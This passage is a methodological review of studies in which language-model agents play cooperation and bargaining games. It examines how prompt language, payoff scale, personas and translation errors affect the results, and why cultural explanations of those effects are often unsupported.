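Under the game's rules, small differences in generosity compound within a single game, so differences in agents' final wealth greatly exaggerate differences in how generous their societies were. If every donor always gave 45% of its units, the agents would finish with an average of about 259 units. The average would be about 604 if every donor always gave 55%, and 30,720 if every donor always gave everything.

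Claude agents generally became more cooperative over generations, GPT-4o agents became less so, and Gemini agents changed little. In the conference version of their paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot average wealth on axes that reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

The models seem to have differed in how they changed the advice they inherited. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. In one pair of examples, a first-generation Claude agent planned to begin by giving 40%, and a tenth-generation agent planned to begin with 62%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20% and 6%. Vallinder and Hughes regard this explanation as tentative because they didn't compare new agents against a fixed population. If it is right, each generation adds the model's own bias to the advice before passing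 it on.

The result also depended on chance. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times for each model with different random seeds, which change the strategies that the first agents write. Cooperation developed in the three Claude runs where first-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54%, but not in the two where they averaged 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that donations must start above some threshold for cooperation to develop. This is plausible, but even if starting donations had no effect, the two failed runs would have the lowest ones by chance one time in ten. A researcher who ran each of two cultural profiles only once could get a cooperative society and a selfish one even if the profiles made no difference to how agents behave.

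In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents became somewhat richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The possibility of punishment alone might have kept them generous, or these runs might have started better by chance.

### Learning from others at a shared lake

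*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies a society of agents that has to preserve a shared stock of fish, which regrows between rounds. The agents choose how hard to fish, can pay to punish one another, see how well some of the others are doing, and vote on a norm for the group. The prompt doesn't give them the formula that links effort to catch, which makes it harder for them to rely on a solution from the training text.

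Each agent also starts with a norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". This resembles a very simple cultural profile, so the experiment gives some idea of how much such a profile can affect the outcome. When fish were plentiful, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long societies lasted, and the mix of altruistic and selfish norms accounted for 2%. When fish were scarce, the model accounted for 6% and the norms for 2%, and the effect of the norms depended on the model.

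How long a society lasts is an awkward measure of cooperation. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed or the first agent starved, so some altruistic societies failed because they fished too little. In the rich lake, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 societies both lasted around 30 rounds. The much larger gap between GPT-4o and the earlier Claude model in the Donor Game may therefore be due more to that game than to the models' general willingness to cooperate.

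Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Societies that could vote but not learn from successful neighbours lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Those that could learn but not vote lasted 17.6, hardly longer than those that could do neither (16.2). Learning may have helped so little partly because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most fish. The researchers checked their design against known findings about people only with simple rule-based agents, so the results don't show that any of the language models learn from each other as people do.

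### Why the default is hard to subtract

Default agents are too generous, but measuring their excess contribution and subtracting it can make the estimate worse. Without punishment, agents using Teo's 7B model contributed 15.56 tokens in the last round and people contributed 3.0, an excess of 12.56. With punishment, the agents contributed 13.59 and people contributed 15.2. Subtracting the same excess from the agents' 13.59 leaves about 1, which is much further from the human figure. The uncorrected figure was closer only because the agents had contributed far too much even without punishment.

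The same difficulty would affect a comparison between cultures. Qwen3-8B already cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a profile of a more cooperative society could not raise its cooperation, and two societies that differ could look identical. In the Donor Game, a profile that raised donations from 45% to 55% would more than double the agents' wealth, so a modest difference in generosity could look like a large difference in reciprocity.

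## The prisoner's dilemma in five prompt languages

Translating the prompt is the easiest way to try to give an agent a culture. The rules and payoffs stay the same, so a change in play may, but need not, reflect norms that came with the language. Han and colleagues used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese and Arabic. They tested xAI's Grok 4.20, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and three small, cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

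Each game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents running the same model. Every agent had either the cooperative or the selfish persona, which gives four pairings, and neither agent knew the other's persona. The researchers also varied the size of the penalties in ten steps and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

### A change that should make no difference

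Most changes to a prompt have no agreed correct effect, so a researcher who sees agents behave differently can't say whether they should have. Changing the size of the penalties is an exception. Han and colleagues took the conventional penalties and multiplied all of them by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Here are the original penalties and the same penalties multiplied by 0.1:

| Choices | Your penalty | Your penalty × 0.1 |
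|---|---|---|
| You defect (A), other cooperates (B) | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 6 | 0.6 |
| You cooperate, other defects | 10 | 1 |

Suppose an agent assigns probability p to the other cooperating. Its expected penalty is 6(1 − p) if it defects and 10(1 − p) + 2p if it cooperates, so cooperating adds 4 − 2p. With the smaller penalties it adds 0.4 − 0.2p. Both differences are positive for every p. Over the whole game, the total penalty from any ten-round plan shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the plans doesn't change. An agent that only tries to minimise its penalties should therefore play the same way at all ten scales.

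None of the five models did. With the languages and personas pooled, their lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales were:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok cooperated least when the penalties were a hundredth of their original size and most when they were double. Its cooperation rate didn't change smoothly with the size of the penalties. In English, it almost always cooperated at ten times and a thousand times the original penalties, but only 72% of the time at a hundred times.

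If an agent also cares about something besides its penalties, such as loyalty to its partner, theory doesn't predict identical play at every scale. A loyal agent should cooperate more as the penalties shrink, because it gives up less by staying loyal. Gemini and Qwen did cooperate somewhat more at the smallest scale than at the largest, while GPT and Grok cooperated less. The models don't seem to be copying people either. In human experiments, larger stakes usually have modest effects, which appear when the sums are large compared with people's incomes. In the models, much of the change came between penalties of a few hundredths and penalties of a few units.

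Grok's cooperation on its opening move varied by 76 percentage points across the scales, before it had any history to react to, so it must have been responding to the printed numbers. Han and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the story and persona may carry more weight as the numbers shrink, and that models break decimals into different chunks of text from whole numbers. In a small check with Gemini, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one point, while making them ten times larger changed it by about ten, so the number of decimal places alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

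This makes it harder to adapt a game to local conditions. Ten dollars is a six-figure sum in Vietnamese dong, so a researcher who translates a prompt and converts the currency changes both the language and the scale of the numbers. Any difference in cooperation could come from either change.

### Cooperation by language

The paper's appendix gives the cooperation rate for every combination of model, language and scale. Each cell in the table below shows the cooperation rate, as a percentage, with the original penalties and then with the penalties divided by 100.

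| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 / 35 | 37 / 65 | 26 / 17 | 69 / 53 | 51 / 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86 / 45 | 55 / 75 | 50 / 49 | 49 / 24 | 47 / 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 / 94 | 78 / 91 | 81 / 72 | 70 / 69 | 83 / 70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 / 47 | 37 / 41 | 45 / 52 | 43 / 48 | 40 / 50 |
| Grok 4.20 | 88 / 14 | 80 / 46 | 99 / 26 | 54 / 39 | 84 / 12 |

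Each figure comes from only 40 games, so gaps of a few points mean little. With the original penalties, Claude cooperated most in Chinese, GPT in English, Gemini in Arabic, and Qwen and Grok in Vietnamese. Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese.

The ranking of languages depends on the units too. GPT cooperated 31 points more in English than in French with the original penalties, but 30 points more in French when the penalties were divided by 100. A researcher who ran only one version could have drawn a plausible conclusion about English-speaking and French-speaking norms of cooperation that the other version would have contradicted.

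Han and colleagues analysed how much of the variation each factor explained, using the 250 averages for each model, language and scale:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Scale having different effects in different models | 17.9% |
| Language having different effects in different models | 17.0% |
| Scale | 5.8% |
| Language having different effects at different scales | 3.6% |
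| Language | 1.5% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

The 1.5% for language covers only the effect that all the models share. If Vietnamese text carried norms that made any agent less cooperative, the effect should appear in that figure. The low figure doesn't rule out a cultural effect, because companies use different training text and different raters, and a model might pick up Vietnamese norms from one company's data and not from another's. But anyone who proposes such an effect has to explain why Vietnamese was the language in which Claude cooperated least and Grok cooperated most.

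An earlier version of the paper, which used three older models and three scales, gave language a much bigger role. Its highlights stated that linguistic framing "rivals model architecture" in shaping behaviour. In the final version, the choice of model accounts for more than twice as much variation as language and its interaction with the model combined.

### A goal sentence that reverses the game

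The mistake in the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which list penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward, could change which option is the selfish one. Suppose an agent takes the goal sentence literally and treats the numbers as points to collect. If the other agent chooses A, choosing B brings 10 points and choosing A brings 6. If the other chooses B, B brings 2 and A brings 0. B is better in both cases, although both agents would get more (6 each) if they both chose A. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but B is now the selfish choice instead of A. The program still records B as cooperation, so two agents that always made the selfish choice would get a perfect score for cooperation.

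The mistake can therefore make a model that usually defects look more cooperative, and one that usually cooperates look less so. With the original penalties, Claude cooperated less than half the time in English, French and Vietnamese, and more than half the time in Arabic and Chinese. GPT cooperated at least half the time in the first three languages and slightly less than half in the other two. Both patterns are what a misread goal would produce. Gemini and Qwen show no such pattern, so perhaps they responded to the word "penalty" and ignored the goal sentence. Because the models responded so differently, no single correction could remove the error from the data.

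The mistake came from the templates of the FAIRGAME framework. Buscemi and colleagues produced these by machine translation, and a native speaker edited each one. Han and colleagues missed the mistake in the earlier version of their paper, where they wrote that native speakers had checked every template and that all the templates described lower penalties as better. For the final version, they compared their prompts with the published templates byte by byte, found the mistake, and kept it so that their experiment would match the original. The mistake doesn't invalidate the test of payoff scales, because each language's wording is the same at every scale.

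Leaving out Arabic and Chinese would not isolate the effect of language, because the reversal between English and French in GPT involves neither of them. The experiment also uses only one translation per language, so it can't show whether two French translations would differ from each other as much as French differs from English (comparisons of bargaining across languages have the same problem). Han and colleagues accept this, and write that their result "does not identify a cultural mechanism".

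### Earlier explanations in terms of culture

Researchers who used the same framework in earlier studies cited culture more readily. In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues ran 3,600 games in the same five languages with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Penalties were generally lower in English, which means more cooperation, and stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral. They suggest that results in French and Arabic varied because the models had difficulty interpreting the game "due to linguistic or cultural differences". If those runs used the templates as published, the conflicting goal sentence is a simpler explanation for some of the Arabic and Chinese results.

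The same researchers also tried to test whether the models were disposed to cooperate or were only reproducing what people have written about the game. They replaced the prison story with one about plane crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together, and described the outcomes in words instead of numbers. Cooperation stayed high, but when asked, the models identified the new story as a prisoner's dilemma, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Comparisons between languages have the same weakness, since the training data may contain different accounts of the game in each language.

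Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism, "Linguistic-Cultural Priming", in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Part of their evidence comes from a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In groups of three, each agent paid either 10 or nothing into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9.

Cooperation began at around 40–60% in both English and Vietnamese, then usually fell faster in Vietnamese. Among agents with a cooperative persona, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may contain clearer cues about norms or draw on more of what the model has learned about fairness and reciprocity, while Vietnamese prompts may encourage agents to maximise their own payoff.

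The gap was largest for GPT-4o, while Mistral Large cooperated at almost the same rate in both languages. If a difference between English and Vietnamese norms caused the gap, it would have to affect GPT-4o strongly and Mistral Large hardly at all. The averages also come from only six to ten runs per model. The experiment does not measure how either prompt affects an agent's ideas about fairness, so the proposed mechanism is a guess.

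The same paper gives two incompatible accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. It uses a classifier trained on simulated play to label each agent's moves with one of four standard strategies. One is tit-for-tat, and another is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| English | mostly win-stay, lose-shift | most unconditional defection |
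| Vietnamese | among the most defection | most unconditional cooperation |
| Chinese | little tit-for-tat | notable preference for tit-for-tat |
| French | moderate to high tit-for-tat | win-stay, lose-shift |

The paper gives a cultural explanation for each version. The main text suggests that defection in Arabic and Vietnamese may reflect cultural assumptions in the training data. The appendix connects cooperation in Vietnamese with collectivist norms, and defection in English with individualism in English-language text. We can't learn much about either result from explanations that fit opposite results equally well.

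The strategy labels are also doubtful. When Han and colleagues used a similar classifier on their newer data, about 95% of the play it labelled tit-for-tat didn't exactly match any of the four strategies. They also found that all five models' next moves depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though the margin was small for Claude. Qwen mostly repeated its own last move, and was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. The appendix of the 2025 paper calls such play "conditional reciprocity" and attributes it to Chinese culture, but that explanation holds only if the agents are reciprocating.

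Letting agents talk doesn't produce a consistent language effect either. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had agents exchange one message before each choice, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. Messages lowered the penalties of Llama 4 Maverick agents in Arabic and in most of the English games, but raised them in Vietnamese. The Llama agents still had lower penalties in Vietnamese than in the other two languages, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Vietnamese makes agents defect. For GPT-4o, messages slightly raised penalties in all three languages.

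The researchers also counted the most common words in the messages. In Vietnamese, one of these was *cùng* ("together"), which they interpret as a consistent drive towards joint decisions. But the words for "both" and "two" were also in the top five. The three words combine into an ordinary Vietnamese phrase for "both", as in "if we both choose option B", and an agent could hardly discuss this game without it.

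In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026), 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas over 100 generations, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation survived in all three languages, but its stability varied. Because the experiment used only one model, it can't show whether the variation comes from the languages themselves or from how GPT-4o handles them.

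### Selfish personas that raised cooperation

Han and colleagues told agents directly that they were cooperative or selfish, but these persona lines often had the opposite of the expected effect. The table shows how many percentage points more the agents cooperated when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish. A negative number means the selfish agents cooperated more.

| | Penalties × 0.01 and × 0.1 | Penalties × 0.25 and above |
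|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When no penalty was above 1, agents with the selfish persona cooperated more than those with the cooperative persona in all five models. With larger penalties, this was still true in Qwen and Grok, but the cooperative persona led to more cooperation in Claude and Gemini, and the choice of persona had almost no effect in GPT. Across all the scales, Qwen agents cooperated 7% of the time with the cooperative persona and 80% with the selfish one.

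The template does not always produce these reversals. In the 2025 experiments with older models, selfish agents mostly defected, as expected. Han and colleagues also tested a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they report separately because Google had marked it as a preview. Its cooperative agents cooperated 55 to 71 points more than its selfish ones at every scale. In another Google model, the same line of text had the opposite effect when penalties were small.

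The mistaken goal sentence can't be the whole explanation. Arabic and Chinese were two of the five languages, so even a complete reversal in both would move the average by only 40 points, and Qwen's gap was much larger at both ends of the scale. Han and colleagues think the story is the most likely cause, though they make no firm claim. A suspect under interrogation can cooperate with the other suspect or with the police, and an agent that took "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police would betray its partner.

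The story alone doesn't explain why the personas changed direction in Claude and Gemini when the penalties became small. The models may sometimes treat small penalties as rewards. This would swap the roles of A and B, as the faulty goal sentence does, so a selfish agent would choose the option that the program records as cooperation. There is a hint of this in Huynh and colleagues' observation that an older Claude model, playing in Vietnamese with the penalties multiplied by 0.1, seemed to be maximising its penalties. An experimenter could check by asking each agent before play which of the four outcomes would be best for it.

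Pooling the two personas also hides how differently they played. Qwen's overall cooperation rate of 44% falls inside the 20–50% range that Bin Tareaf gives for people, but it averages agents that almost never cooperated with agents that usually did. The language comparisons pool the personas too, so Qwen's similar rates in all five languages could conceal larger language differences within each persona. Because every agent had a persona, the experiment can't show how default agents respond to a change of language.

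A cultural profile is a longer and vaguer persona, so it could go wrong in the same way. A reversal is obvious when the prompt is "You are selfish", but the researcher may have no firm expectation of how a paragraph about the customs of a fishing village should change the agent's behaviour. If the profile described generous people and the agents became less cooperative, the researcher could mistake this for a discovery about how those people treat strangers. Running the plain cooperative and selfish personas first, with the same game, numbers and language, would at least show whether the model responds to a description of character in the intended direction.

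## Bargaining in English, Indian languages and Korean

In most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents read their instructions and chose one of two options. Agents that bargain also talk to each other, so the language could affect how firmly they refuse, how politely they ask and how soon they give way. Two studies from 2026 compared bargaining across languages. In one, agents accepted fewer offers in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and in the other, they made far more deals in Korean than in English. Neither study included people, so they can't show whether changing the language made the agents bargain more like its speakers.

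### Offers in the ultimatum game

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. They used four models that were already old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model played every other model in both roles, giving 12 pairings. Each pairing played each of three games 30 times in every language.

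The games come from NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024). In its ultimatum game, the first player has 100 units to divide. Unlike in the standard game, the players can exchange counter-offers, and either can accept. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Agents accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The Punjabi and Gujarati rates differed significantly from the English rate. Opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, averaging 38.0 units compared with 43.3 in English, while those in Hindi and Gujarati were close to the English ones. But neither player's earnings in any of the Indian languages differed significantly from those in English.

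The average payoffs don't seem to match the acceptance rates. If every deal divides 100 units and every failure pays nothing, the two players' average payoffs should add up to the percentage of games that ended in a deal. They add up to 98.3 in English, 96.4 in Hindi, 96.7 in Punjabi and 93.9 in Gujarati, all well above the acceptance rates. Sinha and colleagues count only acceptance by the second player, so their rate may leave out deals that the first player closed by accepting a counter-offer. The program may also have credited the first player with money after some failures. If the first explanation is right, about 3% of negotiations failed in Punjabi and 2% in English, so the real difference between the two languages is small.

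### Buying and selling

In the second game, a seller has an object that cost 40 units to make and a buyer is willing to pay up to 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they bargain over how to divide the 20 units of surplus. Sellers got an average of 7.1 units in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the Indian languages, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The only clear difference from English was in Punjabi, where negotiations took slightly longer, 3.4 rounds instead of 3.1.

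The model mattered far more than the language. In English, GPT-4o got 19 to 20 of the 20 units when it was the seller, and GPT-3.5 got less than one. The effect of language also differed between models. In Gujarati, the average seller's share across all models rose slightly, but GPT-4o's fell to between 13 and 17 units.

Newer models differ from each other too. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran the same games with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, while Gemini tended to beat its opponents in both roles. We can therefore infer little about a fifth model from a language effect averaged over four.

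Agents reached a deal in 97% of the English games and in 99–100% of the games in the Indian languages, but these figures may be misleading because some games are missing. Each language should have 360 games, but the statistics cover only 350 in English, 325 in Gujarati, 319 in Hindi and 308 in Punjabi. If the missing games broke down because of unreadable replies, and we count them as failures, the deal rate falls to 94% in English and 85% in Punjabi, reversing their order.

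### More trade without more gain

In the resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Their prompts tell them to maximise their total resources. Sinha and colleagues measured trade volume as the number of units that changed hands. It averaged 16.1 in English and between 18.6 and 18.8 in the three Indian languages, a clearly significant difference. Yet the average payoff stayed close to 30 for both players in every language.

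The two players' payoffs always average 30, because they own 60 units between them and trade only moves units from one to the other. Swapping eight X for eight Y moves 16 units and swapping nine for nine moves 18, but each player has 30 units after either swap. The extra trade in the Indian languages amounts to about one more unit in each direction.

Under the stated goal, the players in this game have nothing to gain from cooperating, because if one comes out three units ahead, the other must be three units behind. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless describe the game as integrative, meaning that the players can gain by cooperating, and interpret the extra trade as "richer exploration". They contrast it with the ultimatum game and conclude that Indian languages make agents less stable when they compete and more exploratory when they cooperate. Since this game doesn't reward cooperation, the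 comparison can't show that language affects competition and cooperation differently.

The same increase in trade would have mattered in Wang and colleagues' game, where a mixed set of resources was worth more than the same number of identical units. A player with 25 X and 5 Y can make five mixed pairs. Swapping eight X for eight Y raises that to 13, and swapping nine for nine raises it to 14.

Agents may have traded as if variety were valuable, although nobody had told them it was. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 offered ten X for three Y, saying it wanted to diversify its portfolio. In another game, GPT-4 calculated that a trade would leave it with 29 units and called this an improvement on its original 30. More trade could therefore mean that agents were more willing to exchange, or that they understood the goal less well.

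### The missing English instruction

The system prompts were in English in every condition. For the Indian languages, Sinha and colleagues added a line such as "You speak and bargain only in Gujarati. Negotiate accordingly." The English agents had no such line, so the comparison changes both the language of the conversation and whether the agents get an extra instruction about bargaining.

The instruction itself could have an effect. An agent might take "only" as a cue to be strict, or "accordingly" as a cue to bargain as Gujarati speakers supposedly do, which would make the instruction partly a persona. The obvious control is an agent told "You speak and bargain only in English", but the paper reports no such condition. The instruction can't explain everything, though, because Hindi agents were given the same one as Punjabi agents and opened with much higher offers.

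Sinha and colleagues tried three other wordings in the ultimatum game. Two were English paraphrases, and the third gave the instruction in the target language, written in its own script. Each cell below shows the acceptance rate, then the sum of the two players' average payoffs.

| | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93.1% / 98.3 | 88.3% / 96.4 | 84.4% / 93.9 | 86.7% / 96.7 |
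| First paraphrase | 93.3% / 98.3 | 87.5% / 97.5 | 78.3% / 93.3 | 70.0% / 96.7 |
| Second paraphrase | 93.3% / 99.2 | 89.2% / 98.3 | 73.3% / 89.2 | 75.8% / 97.5 |
| In the target language | 91.9% / 98.3 | 83.7% / 95.5 | 75.3% / 89.7 | 68.9% / 88.9 |

Gujarati and Punjabi agents accepted less often than English ones under all four wordings, which is good evidence that the original result did not depend on one particular wording. But the wording strongly affected the size of the gap between English and Punjabi, which ranged from 6 to 23 percentage points. With the first paraphrase, acceptance in Punjabi fell by 17 points while the payoffs still added up to 96.7, so the acceptance rate there doesn't seem to have measured the share of negotiations that produced a payoff.

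With the original wording, ultimatum negotiations took longer in all three Indian languages than in English, but they were shorter in all three when the instruction was in the target language. Sinha and colleagues write that the second version produced no systematically different trends, which is true of acceptance but not of length. They did not test other wordings in the buying or resource exchange games.

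The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat the 360 games in each language as independent when all of them come from the same 12 pairings of four models.

Sinha and colleagues write that the agents' behaviour is not evidence about human negotiators or cultural norms, and that any resemblance to a stereotype is an artefact of what the models learned from text. They argue that evaluations of negotiating agents should not be limited to English, and the changes in acceptance are enough to support that.

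### Buyers and sellers in English and Korean

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) used a much newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, as both buyer and seller. Its 12 scenarios come from a dataset based on the American classifieds site Craigslist, with two each for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Both agents know the listing price, and each has a private target price. The seller opens at the listing price, and the agents then alternate, making an offer, accepting or walking away, for up to 16 turns.

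Suppose the buyer's target is $80 and the seller's is $100. No price meets both targets, so they can make a deal only if at least one of them accepts a price worse than its target.

The buyer had one of three personas. Cooperative buyers were prompted to make concessions readily, headstrong buyers were prompted to hold to their target and concede slowly, and neutral buyers had no persona text. Half of the sellers had the line "You need the cash quickly" in their prompts. Each combination ran three times per scenario in each language, for a total of 432 negotiations. The program could not read two of them, and among the remaining 430, agents reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

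Eom and Khandwekar then repeated the whole experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash. The table shows how often each type of buyer reached a deal:

| Buyer | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

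With Gemini, language made no difference for cooperative buyers, who nearly always reached a deal. It made the most difference for neutral buyers. They would be expected to make more deals than headstrong buyers, who are supposed to hold firm. They did so in Korean, but in English they made fewer.

The wording of the prompts may explain this. Neutral buyers in English tended to treat the target as a hard limit. When the seller was in no hurry, only 4 of their 36 negotiations ended in a deal, and the buyer walked away in 28 of the 32 failures. The headstrong prompt calls for firmness but also includes an instruction to concede when the buyer would otherwise lose the deal. This gave English buyers permission to exceed their target, which the neutral prompt did not. Neutral buyers in Korean seem to have needed this permission less. Much of the headline gap may therefore come from how Gemini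 interpreted a "target" in each language, and Eom and Khandwekar regard the gap's size as specific to this prompt and model.

The line about needing cash had an even larger effect than the language. It raised agreement from 50.0% to 79.9%.

### Who gave way, and at what price

Buyers' first offers were almost the same in English and Korean, but later concessions differed. Eom and Khandwekar measured concessions as a fraction of the distance between the two targets. In Korean, sellers conceded 0.349 more than in English, while buyers conceded 0.086 less. In the example with targets of $80 and $100, a seller would come down by about $7 more in Korean, and a buyer would come up by nearly $2 less.

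Agreed prices were also lower in Korean. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's, the average was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, or roughly $90 and $85 in the example. But these averages cover different sets of negotiations, because only deals have a price and nearly half of the English negotiations ended without one. The averages could differ even if every item that sold in both languages sold for the same amount, if buyers walked away in English from negotiations that they closed at a low price in Korean. Only two of the 12 scenarios had deals in every combination of language, persona and urgency, so Eom and Khandwekar use the prices only to describe completed deals.

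This problem hardly affects the cooperative buyers, who reached a deal in 71 of 72 negotiations in each language. Their average price was still lower in Korean:

| Cooperative buyers | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Seller in no hurry | 0.939 | 0.704 |
| Seller needs cash | 0.751 | 0.428 |

In the example, the seller would get about $5 less in Korean when in no hurry and $6 less when short of cash. So for this one model and persona, changing the language of the prompt and conversation probably does lower the price. We can't tell from this example how much less a Korean-language seller would get from a tougher buyer.

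The results with Qwen are in the same direction but weaker. Agreement was 13.9 percentage points higher in Korean, with a confidence interval reaching down to zero, and sellers again conceded more, though by only 0.121. Twelve of the Korean negotiations took place in English because no prompt specified the reply language, but excluding them did not change the gap. Eom and Khandwekar call the Qwen results "directional support" and don't count them as a replication.

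### Politeness as an explanation

Refusing an offer or naming a different price can embarrass or offend the other party, and linguists call such moves face-threatening acts. Eom and Khandwekar used Qwen3.7 Flash to mark these moves in the Gemini transcripts and record whether the speaker softened them. The moves were about equally common in English and Korean. Sellers softened 3.6% of them in English and 11.7% in Korean, while buyers softened 44.9% in English and 51.6% in Korean.

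The paper's abstract presents this as the reason agreement was higher in Korean, but the main text says that the labels do not establish a mechanism. That caution is justified, because buyers softened their refusals far more than sellers did in both languages, yet sellers conceded more in Korean. Even in Korean, sellers left almost nine in ten of their refusals unsoftened. The labels are also uncertain, since the researchers only spot-checked them informally. Korean marks politeness in verb endings, so a judge might find more softening in a Korean sentence than in an equivalent translation.

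Eom and Khandwekar warn against attributing the softer refusals to Korean manners, because their Korean condition is a translated American marketplace. It keeps the American locations and dollar prices, and they state that the experiment is not evidence about Korean markets or human negotiators. Even an agent that has learned the customs of a Korean second-hand market has little reason to follow them when selling a sofa for dollars in an American city.

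Translation can also change the tone of a listing. When Gemini translated the scenarios, it added friendly closing lines to 4 of the 12 Korean descriptions, such as an invitation to message the seller. A fluent Korean speaker on the team found and removed them. Without that check, the translation would have made the Korean sellers seem warmer, regardless of how agents bargain in Korean. The same speaker checked the personas, but nobody measured whether the Korean version of "headstrong" sounds as stubborn as the English one. A difference in strength between two adjectives is much harder to spot than the error in the Arabic and Chinese prisoner's dilemma prompts, which was a contradiction that a careful reader could find.

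Eom and Khandwekar changed the language of the instructions and the conversation together, while Sinha and colleagues kept the instructions in English, so neither study separates the effect of the instruction language from that of the conversation language. The studies also used different games and models. We can't tell whether the opposite results for Korean and Punjabi come from the languages or from differences in study design.

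### The language a model reasons in

A model can plan in a different language from the one it replies in. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) tested this with three negotiation games in English, German and Italian. They compared models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it replies.

In one of the games, the players divide a set of objects that they value differently. For example, they might divide one book, two hats and two balls. If the first player values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at 0, while the second values the book at 6 and each hat or ball at 1, the first can take both balls and a hat for 9 points, and the second can take the book and the other hat for 7. A good deal in this game makes the pair better off, unlike in the resource exchange game.

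Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the quality of the outcome with how reliably the models followed the rules. Averaged over the three games, reasoning raised GPT-5's score a great deal in every language:

| GPT-5 | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 62.5 | 57.1 | 63.5 |
| With reasoning | 95.2 | 94.1 | 88.1 |

GPT-5 cost about four times as much to run with reasoning as without it. Reasoning also changed the ranking of the languages. Italian did slightly better than the others without reasoning, but clearly worse than the others with it. A researcher who compared languages in only one mode could miss this change.

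Hakimov and colleagues found that open-weight models mostly reasoned in English, whatever language they were negotiating in. Only 6% of their reasoning messages were in German in the German games and 3% were in Italian in the Italian games, compared with 84% in both cases for Claude 4. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar difference between models in the short explanations their agents gave for each move. GPT-4o wrote these in the language of the conversation, while the other models often used English.

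An agent that plans in English and then writes its offer in Italian might be following English-language norms, which is a problem for any cultural explanation of a language effect. Any difference in its behaviour could come from how it read the prompt or phrased the offer.

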